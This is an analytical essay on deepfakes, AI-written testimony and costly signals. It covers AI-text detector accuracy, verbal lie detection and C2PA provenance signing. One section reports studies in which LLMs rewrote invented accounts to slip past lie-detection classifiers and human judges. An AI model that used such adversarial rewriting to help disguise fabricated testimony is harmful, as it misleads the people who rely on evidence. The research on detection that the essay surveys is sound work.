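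Habgood-Coote also described most deepfakes as "superbly janky" and stressed the skill, computing power and large image sets that good ones required. That part is out of date, because a typed description is now enough to produce a short, realistic clip with matching sound. The argument about norms doesn't depend on fakes being difficult to make, but it applies mainly to people with a job or reputation to lose. Norms offer little protection against an anonymous account, and the history suggests that new ones can take decades to form.

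Rini anticipated the objection that society had already survived Photoshop, and her best reply is that video was still there to back up photographs. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter's arm, and claimed that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Reporters then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them overnight.

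Somebody could today, so Rini is right that Photoshop is a poor guide to what comes next. Yet two videos would still be strong evidence if they came from bystanders with no link to the accuser, though not if they came from the accuser's own phone. The value of footage increasingly depends on who had it and who vouches for it, which favours Habgood-Coote. Keith Raymond Harris, whose work Cavedon-Taylor surveys, similarly argues that footage from an appropriate source should keep most of its value.

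Habgood-Coote also suggests that people can check one person's testimony against another's, without recordings to back it up. People managed this before the nineteenth century. Rini answers that nobody alive has had to, and that the change would be harmful. It would also harm some people more than others. She notes that smartphone videos of police brutality let Black Americans confront a public that had not believed them.

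### How much mimicry can a signal survive?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that the threat is serious. Animal signals stay useful although some animals cheat, and they describe four reasons why:

- The animals may have a common interest, as nestlings and parents do when the nestlings beg for food.
- The signal may be physically hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders vibrate a contested web, and the vibration gives away their weight.
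- Cheating may cost more than honest signalling.
- Others may punish cheats. Rhesus monkeys harass a companion that finds food and fails to call.

They argued in 2022 that all four also protect photographs and videos. The argument that faking takes more effort than recording has weakened most. It assumed that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skill and plenty of footage, while a child could take a genuine photograph. Describing an event to a video generator is now about as easy as filming it, and is still possible after the event is over. The physical constraint has weakened too, because although a camera can still record only the light that reaches it, viewers often can't tell whether a picture came from a camera.

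Common interest still keeps relatives honest when they share holiday photographs, but it is usually missing in disputes, when people most want evidence. The threat of punishment still deters fabrication by photojournalists and others who can be identified.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga also point out that cheats depend on honest signallers. If harmless striped snakes became too common, predators would stop avoiding stripes. The same effect should limit the number of fakes, but the limit depends on how much they cost to make. If a fake costs £1 and earns £1,000 when someone believes it, faking is profitable as long as more than one in a thousand is believed. Well before the success rate fell that low, most viewers would have stopped believing genuine videos too.

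The flower example is more helpful. Pollinators may keep visiting flowers even when most are empty imitations, if a wasted visit does them little harm and missing a full flower does them a lot. In the same way, a doubtful clip can be worth following up when that takes only a phone call, but it would be a bad basis for sacking a doctor.

### A catch-22 for honest politics

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, finds no evidence that deepfakes have had a significant effect on any election. If they were as dangerous to democracy as pessimists feared, such effects should have appeared by now. He cites an analysis of attempts in ten countries during 2023, which concluded that the fakes made little difference to the results. Poor quality doesn't explain this, since as early as 2019 fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice well enough to get $243,000 out of a British energy company.

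Cavedon-Taylor argues that politics already contains so much spin and lying that voters take little at face value, so deepfakes have little to damage. The catch-22 is that making politicians more truthful would probably make voters more trusting, and trusting voters are easier to fool with a deepfake, but without reform the lies continue. He presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and claims only that deepfakes are one reason against reform, which other reasons may outweigh.

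The election record weakens Rini's argument less than he suggests. She said she worried mainly about the loss of trust in genuine recordings and its effect on speakers, and honesty could decline slowly without changing the result of any election. His examples also end in 2024, when convincing video was harder to make.

The catch-22 leaves out the harm of disbelieving true claims. Suppose voters hear 100 political claims, half of them false, and believe none. They wrongly dismiss 50 true claims. Now suppose reform cuts the number of false claims to 10, including some deepfakes attracted by the new trust, and voters believe everything. They make 10 mistakes instead of 50, so they are worse off only if believing a false claim does more than five times as much harm as dismissing a true one. That could happen with a deepfake on the eve of a close vote, but this narrow danger isn't a general reason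 to leave politics dishonest.

### Private life, screenshots and text

Rini limits the backstop to public events. Most people don't expect to be recorded at home, so fear of a recording can't have kept them honest there. Much the same is true of medical consultations. A great deal of first-person testimony therefore never had this backstop.

Fukuda's case shows what people may still lose in private life. The recording existed only because the reporter made it on her phone. With phones, people in her position could prove what a powerful person had said to them when no one else was listening. Such recordings are now especially open to doubt, because the accuser both makes and keeps them.

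Written messages also gave claims about private life a partial backstop. People who know that an email will survive have some reason not to lie about what they wrote, and others can use the email to correct them if they do. But a screenshot of a message has only ever shown words that somebody typed, not the event itself, so Rini's contrast between seeing and being told barely applies to it. Some of the other arguments extend to private claims and to text better than others.

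| Argument | Private events | Screenshots and text |
|---|---|---|
| Rini: recordings check testimony | Rarely, since people seldom expected a recording | In part: a saved message can expose a later denial |
| Fallis: fakes reduce information | Yes, for any record the claimant offers | Yes, since the ratio applies to any evidence |
| Matthews: true beliefs among fakes | Yes, when invented accounts surround a true one | Yes, including text with no image |
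| Habgood-Coote: norms support trust | Only where someone answerable keeps a record, as a clinic does | Strong for an official letter, weak for an anonymous post |
| Atencia-Linares and Artiga: signals survive some cheating | Weakly, since interests often conflict and strangers escape punishment | Weakly, since invented text now costs almost nothing |
| Cavedon-Taylor: trust attracts fakes | Yes, on the scale of a support group | Yes, a trusted forum is a good place to plant a story |

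Matthews's comparison fits the patient's forum closely. Suppose she is real and honest, the other fifty complaints on the page are made up, and a reader happens to believe hers. The patient is a good source, unlike Lackey's bird expert, who was dishonest and right by accident, but the reader was lucky to pick her. Studying her prose more closely may not help the reader, but the clinic's log of the visit would.

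## Can readers or software tell a lived account from an invented one?

A reader who can't get the clinic's log can still study the patient's wording or paste her post into an AI-text detector. Either way, the reader mostly learns whether AI wrote the words, which doesn't establish whether a real patient posted them or whether the appointment went as she says.

| How the complaint came about | AI wrote the words | A real patient stands behind it | The events happened |
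|---|---|---|---|
| The patient types it herself | No | Yes | Yes |
| She makes rough notes and an LLM writes them up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She types it herself but makes up the doctor's remark | No | Yes | In part |
| Someone with a grudge invents a patient and types the post | No | No | No |
| The same person has an LLM invent the patient | Yes | No | No |

The second row is common in practice. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) tested stories that AI had built from community members' real responses. Some readers felt uneasy when they learned this, though many still thought the stories reflected real concerns.

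### Guessing who wrote the words

People were already bad at spotting AI-written personal text before ChatGPT came out. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions for professional, dating and Airbnb profiles, some taken from real sites and the rest generated by language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether they were right made much difference.

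Participants agreed with each other more than random guessers would, because they relied on the same misleading cues. They took first-person speech and talk of family as signs of a human author, but both were about as common in the AI's profiles. They also tended to blame grammatical mistakes on AI, though humans made more of them. Nonsense and repetition were better clues, and a rule based on those two alone would have been right 58.8% of the time. The researchers then selected AI-generated profiles with the features people associate with humans. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans wrote.

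Newer experiments mostly gave similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was usually close to chance. Only 2 of the 24 results for text were clearly above 50%. That count slightly understates how often readers beat chance, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters, so a result from only two raters could never count as clearly above 50%. In one such study, the two raters recognised AI-written personal statements for a physiotherapy course 97% and 99% of the time. In another study, 17 people who read medical school applications were right 56% of the time. For product reviews, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found an accuracy of 50.8%. Readers were especially likely to misjudge fake negative reviews, which are the closest thing in these studies to an invented complaint.

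Experience with LLMs can make readers much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), frequent users labeled 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. But they were judging articles rather than personal accounts, and most readers can't consult four other experts.

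Feedback can help too. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants who saw the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Forum readers are in much the same position, since they rarely find out who wrote a post.

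The hardest case may be a human draft that an LLM has polished. In a November 2026 experiment, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, 2026) showed 214 people real posts from before 2020 and versions that an LLM had refined. Participants were right about which was which 49% of the time, and on average they trusted both kinds equally. The prompt that raised trust most told the LLM to make the post more exciting and to add an idea that wasn't in the original. The invented idea may not have caused the increase in trust, but it evidently didn't prevent it.

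In most of these experiments, people knew they were looking for AI. *Most People Do Not Realize* (Alumni Association of the University of Michigan, 2026) reports a study which found that most people don't stop to ask whether AI wrote a personal message. One small experiment in Ramos's review suggests that knowing AI might be involved helps people judge correctly. People who knew they might be chatting with an AI were right about their partner 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned.

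### Marks of truth in a witness's words

Psychologists have long tried to judge whether the events in an account happened, starting from the idea that people describe what they lived through differently from what they made up. According to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, one widely studied checklist, Criteria-Based Content Analysis, has 19 criteria, all of them signs of truthfulness. Another, Reality Monitoring, has eight. It rests on the theory that memories of real experiences contain more sensory and contextual detail, such as sounds, places and the order of events, than memories of imagined ones.

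The amount of detail in a statement is, on its own, a useful sign of whether it is true. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes earlier work in which people who judged directly whether a statement was true were right 50% to 52% of the time. When people rated only how detailed the statement was, their ratings separated true from false statements with 65% to 70% accuracy.

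But liars also know that detail is convincing. The verifiability approach therefore counts only details that someone could check, such as activities with named people, events that a camera may have recorded, and anything that leaves a receipt or a phone record. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* compares a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary, which is hard to check, with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. A liar wants enough detail to sound honest but doesn't want to be caught, so the safest details are those that are hard to check.

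The review *Verbal Lie Detection* reports a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, with a standardised difference of 0.42. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time. The gap grows when interviewers ask for details they can check, because truth-tellers have more to add.

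### What an LLM can and cannot supply

An LLM can easily supply richness, feeling and sensory detail. Kleinberg and his co-authors used 243 true autobiographical stories and 262 invented ones, and had an LLM rewrite the invented ones to sound true. Human readers and lie-detection software each did no better than chance when the LLM tailored the rewrites to them. Rewrites tailored to the other kind of judge worked less well, and the software still classified 63% to 78% of the stories correctly.

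Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how well people and an LLM could disguise lies that a classifier had confidently recognised. With up to ten attempts each, the LLM got 90.6% of the lies past the classifier and people got 52.7%. When the researchers asked the LLM only to paraphrase, without mentioning lying, 35.4% still got through. The LLM's rewrites also scored higher on Reality Monitoring whether it was trying to make a lie sound true or a truth sound false. If an honest patient and a liar both ask an LLM to tidy their posts, the results may therefore show the same signs of truthfulness.

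An LLM can easily write checkable details. It can say that a patient took the number 25 bus and complained to a receptionist called Denise, but if nobody called Denise works at the clinic, one phone call will expose the invention. Liars used to leave such details out for fear of that call. Someone who posts under an invented name has less to fear, so a reader now learns less from counting checkable details than from checking a few of them.

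*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines 366 first-person anecdotes about the life of its author, a writer. She had used LLMs to produce them from very little biographical information. An AI auditor checked the anecdotes against her memoirs, talks and other records. It could confirm only 12 and found that 19 contradicted the record. The invented details included children she doesn't have.

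This is weak evidence because it concerns one person studying herself, relies mostly on an AI's verdicts, and includes no comparison with her true anecdotes. Most of what happens to people never gets into their papers, so many true stories would also have gone unconfirmed. The 19 contradictions are stronger evidence, but they make up only 5% of the anecdotes, so checking an invented scene against an archive usually wouldn't expose it. A clinic's appointment list is a better test because it should include every real visit, but it wouldn't catch a real patient who makes up only the doctor's remark.

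### How accurate are AI-text detectors?

Software is now better than most people at recognising AI text. In *TURING* (2026), two detection tools reached 88% accuracy, well above the human judges. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme through GPTZero, a commercial detector. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was released, so its false-alarm rate on such essays must be very low. They counted only high-confidence flags, which reduces false alarms but misses more AI text.

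The programme's admissions officers agreed moderately well with GPTZero. Given one essay that GPTZero had flagged and one that it hadn't, they would rate the flagged one as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, so this figure doesn't measure the officers' accuracy.

Since 2023, people have worried that AI detectors falsely flag the work of non-native English writers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which one of seven detectors flagged nearly 98% of English essays by Chinese students. However, Isley and his co-authors found no sign that GPTZero made more false alarms on international applicants or on people who had taken an English test.

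Other detectors are still very unreliable. In August 2026, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. Four detectors flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts, and four flagged fewer than 1%. A low rate doesn't prove that a detector works, because one that never flagged anything would score zero. Human editing cut one detector's false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study left out commercial products, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

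In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) report the test that comes closest to a patient forum, using about 60,000 Reddit posts, many of them long first-person stories. A detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones as AI-generated. The gap is small, and results from a detector that old are weak evidence about current tools.

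Short posts are a particular problem for detectors. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that the same cut-off score produced very different false-alarm rates for different kinds of text, and it recommends against basing a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

Detectors could also look at how a story is built. *StoryScope* (2026) used only narrative features to separate AI fiction from human fiction, scoring 93.2% on a measure that balances misses against false alarms. The AI stories had tidier cause and effect and followed chronological order more strictly. These differences may not carry over to complaints, since an honest patient would also try to explain in order what happened and why it mattered.

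### What is a flag worth?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented accounts and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, and a forum runs 10,000 accounts through it. If 5% of the accounts are invented, the detector flags 450 of the 500 inventions and 190 of the 9,500 true accounts, so 70% of the flags are correct. If only 1% are invented, it flags 90 inventions and 198 true accounts, so 31% of the flags are correct. The detector has the same likelihood ratio, 45, in both cases, but in the second there are fewer inventions to catch and slightly more true accounts to flag wrongly.

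The detector's overall false-alarm rate of 2% can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If it wrongly flags 10% of true accounts by non-native speakers, and 5% of that group's accounts are invented, only 32% of its flags on their accounts are right.

### Asking detectors to agree

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) proposes that forensic examiners reduce false alarms by requiring detectors to corroborate each other. Ali compares this to Scots criminal law, under which one witness alone can't prove a crucial fact. He tested three public detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images posted on X in April 2026 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014.

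When one of the three detectors was enough to flag an image, the system caught 95.7% of the AI images but also flagged 20.7% of the photographs. Requiring two to agree cut false alarms to 1.7% of the photographs but caught only 69.5% of the AI images. If 5% of the images in a case file were AI-generated, that change would raise the share of correct flags from 20% to 69%. Requiring all three to agree removed the false alarms but caught only 6.5% of the AI images.

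The detectors' mistakes overlapped. Two of them agreed on 33 of the 2,000 photographs, compared with about 19 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Requiring two detectors to agree may also be no better than using one good detector. In a smaller test by Ali, the commercial detector Hive alone caught 84% of the AI images and flagged none of 200 photographs. When Ali added Hive and a check for a hidden watermark to the three public detectors, agreement between any two of the five caught 91.5%, with 2% false alarms. Old Flickr photographs also poorly represent the screenshots and letters that people post with a complaint.

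Two detectors may agree, but both test only whether AI made the image, so their agreement doesn't corroborate the patient's story. Independent corroboration would have to come from a source she doesn't control, such as the clinic's log.

### AI-written does not mean untrue

The 90% in the earlier example was for a detector that recognises *invented* accounts, but text detectors recognise AI writing. Suppose AI writes 80% of invented accounts and 20% of true ones, because many honest people want help with their wording. The 20% is a guess, but the detector in the r/ADHD study flagged about that share of posts from 2025.

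A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text will then flag about 72% of invented accounts and 20% of true ones. An invented account is therefore only 3.7 times as likely to be flagged as a true one, whereas AI text is 45 times as likely to be flagged as human text. If 5% of accounts are invented, only 16% of flagged accounts are invented. Even a perfect AI-text detector would raise that to only 17%.

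Readers who treat AI wording as a sign of lying will also wrongly suspect some groups more often than others. In the 2025 admissions cycle that Isley and his co-authors studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme had banned AI, so AI wording mattered there whether or not the essay was true. A patient forum usually has no such rule, and a patient writing in her second language has a good reason to ask an LLM for help. Someone with a grudge who invents a patient and writes the complaint without an LLM would get past the detector 98% of the time.

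## What makes a true claim hard to imitate?

A detector searches a text for traces a liar may have left. Readers can also ask for evidence that would be too hard for a liar to supply. This kind of evidence is called a costly signal, and people can believe it because it is harder for a liar to produce than for an honest person. A letter from the patient's clinic used to be one, since the patient only had to find it, while a liar had to forge it.

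### Spence's job applicants

The idea comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell which applicants will be productive but can see how much education each has. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half, counting time and effort as well as money.

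Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied for the higher wage would have only 0.5 left after the cost of studying, which is less than the wage of 1 available with no education. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, and so does better by studying. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's guess that education indicates productivity turns out to be right. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has this effect, because everybody would study if it were below 1 and nobody would if it were above 2.

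The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains that Spence assumed education doesn't make anyone more productive. In his model, employers learn something from a person's education only because some people can get it more easily than others. If it were equally easy for everyone, everyone would get the same amount and employers would learn nothing from it.

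Spence also remarked that these costs substitute for reputation. People who deal repeatedly with the same audience have a reason to be reliable, but most job seekers appear too rarely for that reason to apply. The same is true of a patient who posts one complaint in her life.

### Must a signal hurt the honest?

The handicap principle in biology is a similar idea. Amotz Zahavi proposed it in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which he thought endangered the males that carried them. He argued that a signal is reliable because it burdens the animal that sends it, and even wastes its resources.

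Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that it is a mistake to think signals are honest because they are costly. Biologists widely took a 1990 model by Alan Grafen as proof of the principle, but the model depends on the same increase in display being more costly for low-quality males than for high-quality ones. High-quality males signal honestly in spite of the cost, and selection favours keeping it low. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that an honest signal can cost the signaller nothing, or even benefit it, as long as exaggerating would leave a cheat worse off. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports experiments with human participants that tested the two views against each other. The results supported the view that honesty depends on costs that differ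 between senders.

Putting people through an ordeal doesn't make their testimony credible. A forum could require patients to copy out their complaints three times by hand, but that would be as tedious for an honest patient as for a liar. Asking for permission to see the clinic's log would work better. A truthful patient would have to sign and give up some privacy, but the log would expose someone who was never there.

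Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when a patient tells her doctor where it hurts. In a dispute, it does little to separate honest people from liars, because both can say the same words just as easily. A detailed complaint with a matching letter used to be more than cheap talk, but now it is little more than that unless somebody checks it.

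### The condition for separating honest people from liars

A signal separates honest people from liars when:

*honest person's cost < benefit of being believed < liar's cost*

Honest people won't bother to send the signal if the burden of sending it outweighs the benefit, but liars will send it too if the benefit outweighs the burden for them.

Suppose a clinic pays £500 to any patient who can show a letter proving it cancelled her operation. A truthful patient spends £10 worth of time finding hers. When a convincing forgery cost £1,000, nobody would forge a letter to get £500, but if a forgery costs £5, a liar makes £495.

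A penalty can restore the separation. If liars face a £5,000 penalty and a 10% chance of detection, lying costs them £505 on average (£500 in penalties and £5 for the forgery), just more than the £500 they gain. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost is only £255, so lying still pays. Liars break even when the chance of detection is 9.9%, or 9% if those who are caught also have to return the £500.

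Here, a lie counts as detected only if someone identifies the liar and makes him pay. If the clinic exposes 10% of false claims but can trace only half of the people behind them, the effective chance is 5% and the penalty no longer deters lying. It also won't deter a liar who has no money or wrongly thinks nobody will catch him. If a false claim brought £5,000 instead of £500, the same penalty would work only if detection were almost certain.

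Penalties can also deter honest people. The AI-text detector in the earlier example flagged 20% of true accounts. If everyone it flagged had to pay £5,000, making a true claim would cost £1,000 on average, twice what it brings in, so truthful patients would keep quiet as well as liars. A check against the clinic's records that wrongly flagged 1% of truthful patients would add only £50 on average to the £10 cost of claiming, so they would still have good reason to claim.

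Liars differ in what they stand to gain and how much risk they accept, so a signal that is difficult or risky to fake usually deters only some of them. This is still useful because a smaller share of liars will show the signal, which raises its likelihood ratio.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Job applications provide the best direct evidence of a written signal losing its value. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

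An LLM scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the freelancer had tailored each one to the job. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. The measure of effort was the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

Even that small effort was informative. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Freelancers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher, and higher scorers were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

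In jobs posted after 26 March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and scores no longer predicted five-star ratings. Proposals from the website's AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so the drop in employers' interest wasn't due to proposals looking alike. Effort still predicted good work, but employers couldn't observe it directly and could no longer reliably infer it from the writing.

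Galdin and Silbert observed all of this, but their figures for who gets hired come from a simulation. They modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, inferring freelancers' ability and costs of doing the work from their prices and effort, then simulated the same market with written proposals that had no value as signals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average pay fell by 5%. Employers could still see ratings and work history, but these explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, so they did badly when competition shifted to price.

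The simulation changes only the signal, whereas LLMs may also have changed what freelancers can do and which jobs employers post. The simulation also removes the signal completely, but in the real market of 2024, tailoring still had more than half its former value. The simulation therefore shows where such a market could end up rather than where it was in 2024.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers on the same website responded when it gave some subscribers the AI writing tool in April 2023. In more than five million applications, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. Employers relied more on work history instead, and the correlation between replies and the website's reputation score rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring or wages over about five months, and so no sign of the simulated fall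 in pay.

Tailoring also lost value in letters that freelancers wrote without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which ones they were. A patient who carefully writes her own complaint has the same problem. The comparison is imperfect because employers read the letters to judge ability, while her readers want to know whether she is telling the truth.

Text can remain a useful signal even when it becomes easier to write. In an interview about his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make skill easier to recognise under some conditions. In *Labor market signals* (2026), LLMs improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Style may also matter less in testimony if readers check the facts.

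### What still costs a liar something?

| Signal | What a liar must spend | Is AI lowering that cost? |
|---|---|---|
| A long public record | Years of preparation, or the price of an old account | Yes for posts, much less for dealings with real people |
| A named identity with something to lose | A job, friends or a good name, if the lie comes out | Not for a real identity, but invented ones are cheaper |
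| A sworn statement | The risk of prosecution | Not the penalty, but perhaps the chance of detection |
| Live questioning | Preparation, and the risk of a contradiction | Yes in text and on calls, little in a room without devices |
| Meeting in person | A real person's time, and a face that others may recognise later | Hardly |
| Someone else who vouches | Whatever it takes to deceive or bribe a person with a reputation | Only if nobody checks that this person exists |

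A public record is hard to fake because a liar can't backdate it. Someone who decides today to invent a patient can't make a forum show that she was posting about her illness in 2019. But an LLM can post as hundreds of invented patients for years at little cost, so a fraudster who plans ahead can have old accounts ready. A record that needed other people's cooperation, such as a freelancer's history of paid jobs, is harder to fake this way.

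A name adds weight only if it belongs to a real person who would suffer from being exposed, which is why some websites check identities. But honest accusers and liars may face some of the same risks. A nurse who publicly accuses her hospital, for example, may lose her job whether or not she is right. Her name is a useful signal because of what else she would lose if she were lying, such as the trust of colleagues who know what happened.

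Sworn statements work like the £5,000 penalty. Under United States federal law, perjury carries up to five years in prison, but that does little to deter a liar who expects nobody to check. AI leaves the punishment unchanged but can supply consistent false records that make the lie harder to expose.

Under live questioning, a truthful person can rely on memory, while a liar has to invent answers that fit everything he has already said. LLMs can help him do this in a text chat, where he can paste in each question, or on a call, where he can read answers from a screen or use a cloned voice. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests for more valuable jobs. These conversations and tests are probably most useful in person.

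Meeting in person mostly tests whether a patient exists. Someone who had an LLM invent a hundred patients would need a hundred actors to attend the meetings, but a real patient who made up only what the doctor said could attend as easily as an honest one.

The value of vouching also depends on what the person vouching could know. A friend can confirm that the patient is real and described the appointment that evening, but not what the doctor said. The more the friend would lose by vouching for a lie, the more a liar would have to offer for their help. A cryptographic signature can't replace vouching, because signing a false statement is as easy as signing a true one.

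### Truthful people who can't afford the signal

The main objection to relying on costly signals is that doing so can silence people who are poor, frightened or anonymous. Suppose an employer has kept back £500 in wages from a cleaner who has no work permit. Swearing a statement would cost her a day's pay, £80, and giving her name would carry a 5% risk of deportation, a loss she puts at £20,000. Her expected cost is £1,080, more than twice what she could recover, so she says nothing, while her employer can easily pay a lawyer to prepare a sworn denial.

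Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not others, because how hard it is to acquire may be related to one ability and not another. So if people need money and safety to swear a statement, a sworn statement is mainly evidence that they have both.

It is unclear how often this happens. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers' greater reliance on work history may favour established freelancers over newcomers, but they present this as a possibility, not a finding. The cleaner's case is plausible even without survey data, and surveys are unlikely to include people in her position.

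A signal that takes effort or risk to send should count in a claim's favor, but its absence shouldn't be treated as a sign of lying. Suppose 30% of truthful people are able to swear a statement and 1% of liars take the risk. A sworn statement then has a likelihood ratio of 30, while the lack of one has a ratio of about 0.7. The lack of a sworn statement should therefore lower a complaint's probability of being true only from 50% to 41%.

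Institutions can also make it easier to tell the truth without making testimony less reliable. A charity can pay the cleaner's lost wages and send someone to meet her after work. Liars could get the same help, but they would still face the penalty for lying. Her immigration risk is harder to remove and may require a legal guarantee that complaining about wages won't lead to deportation.

Sometimes the listener can take on the burden of testing a claim instead. According to the Tuck School of Business, Galdin also suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. A labour inspector can likewise respond to an anonymous complaint by examining the employer's payroll. The complaint may be easy to fabricate, but it only has to justify an inspection, and the payroll records can provide stronger evidence.

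Confidential vouching goes further, because it lets a frightened person rely on someone else's reputation. The cleaner gives her name and documents to a union official, who questions her. The official then states publicly, under their own name but without revealing hers, that she exists, that she worked there and that her payslips match her account. A liar would have to deceive someone who can ask questions and check the answers. An official who handles many such cases also has a reputation to protect, which Spence's job seekers did not.

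Confidential vouching works only if the official would suffer for vouching carelessly and the audience knows what the official checked. An official who takes the cleaner's word for everything just repeats her testimony under a better-known name. The cleaner also has to trust that her name won't leak and that no court will order the official to reveal it. Someone who knows no union official, lawyer or doctor may have nobody to ask, so this kind of vouching helps most where an organisation offers it free to people it has never met.

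## What can signed files and watermarks prove?

The neighbour who photographed the bent railing can vouch for her picture, but few people who see it online will know her. Camera makers, software companies and AI developers have tried to make files like hers easier to check by recording their provenance, meaning where they came from and what people did to them. They mainly use Content Credentials, which are signed provenance data attached to a file, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns that AI generators put in their output.

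### How a phone signs a photograph

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Version 2.3 of its technical specification, C2PA (2026), uses a photograph as its main example. If the neighbour's phone supports the standard, it does the following when she takes the picture:

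1. It computes a hash of the file. This is a short string of characters that comes out differently if anyone changes the data it covers.
2. It writes a set of statements called assertions. These can include the phone's model, the time, the location and a thumbnail.
3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a document called a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature.
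4. It adds a certificate, in which a certification authority confirms who holds the key. The holder here is the phone, as a product, rather than the neighbour.

The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the phone embeds in the image file. Checking software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. A separate authority can add a timestamp to show that the signed file existed by a certain moment. Without a timestamp, the manifest fails the check once the certificate expires.

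Under the specification, a manifest is "valid" if its signature checks out and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also comes from an authority the checker accepts. "Trusted" therefore describes the certificate, not the picture.

### From the phone to the newspaper

Suppose the neighbour sends the file to her local paper, where an editor crops and brightens it. The phone's hash no longer matches the picture, so the editing program creates a new manifest with a new hash and a list of the changes. It keeps the phone's manifest inside the new one as an "ingredient". The paper's publishing software then adds its own manifest.

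| Stage | What a checker can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | A phone of this model signed it, and the protected data haven't changed | Whether a lorry bent the railing |
| After the edit | The editing program signed this version and recorded that the phone's credential passed | What the editor cropped out, unless the checker has the original |
| On the paper's website | The publishing software signed this version, and it hasn't changed since | Whether the caption is true |
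| Screenshot on social media | Usually nothing | All of the above |

After the edit, the checker relies partly on the editing program. C2PA's *FAQs* say that fully checking an ingredient requires the original data. Without it, a checker can confirm only that an earlier check took place.

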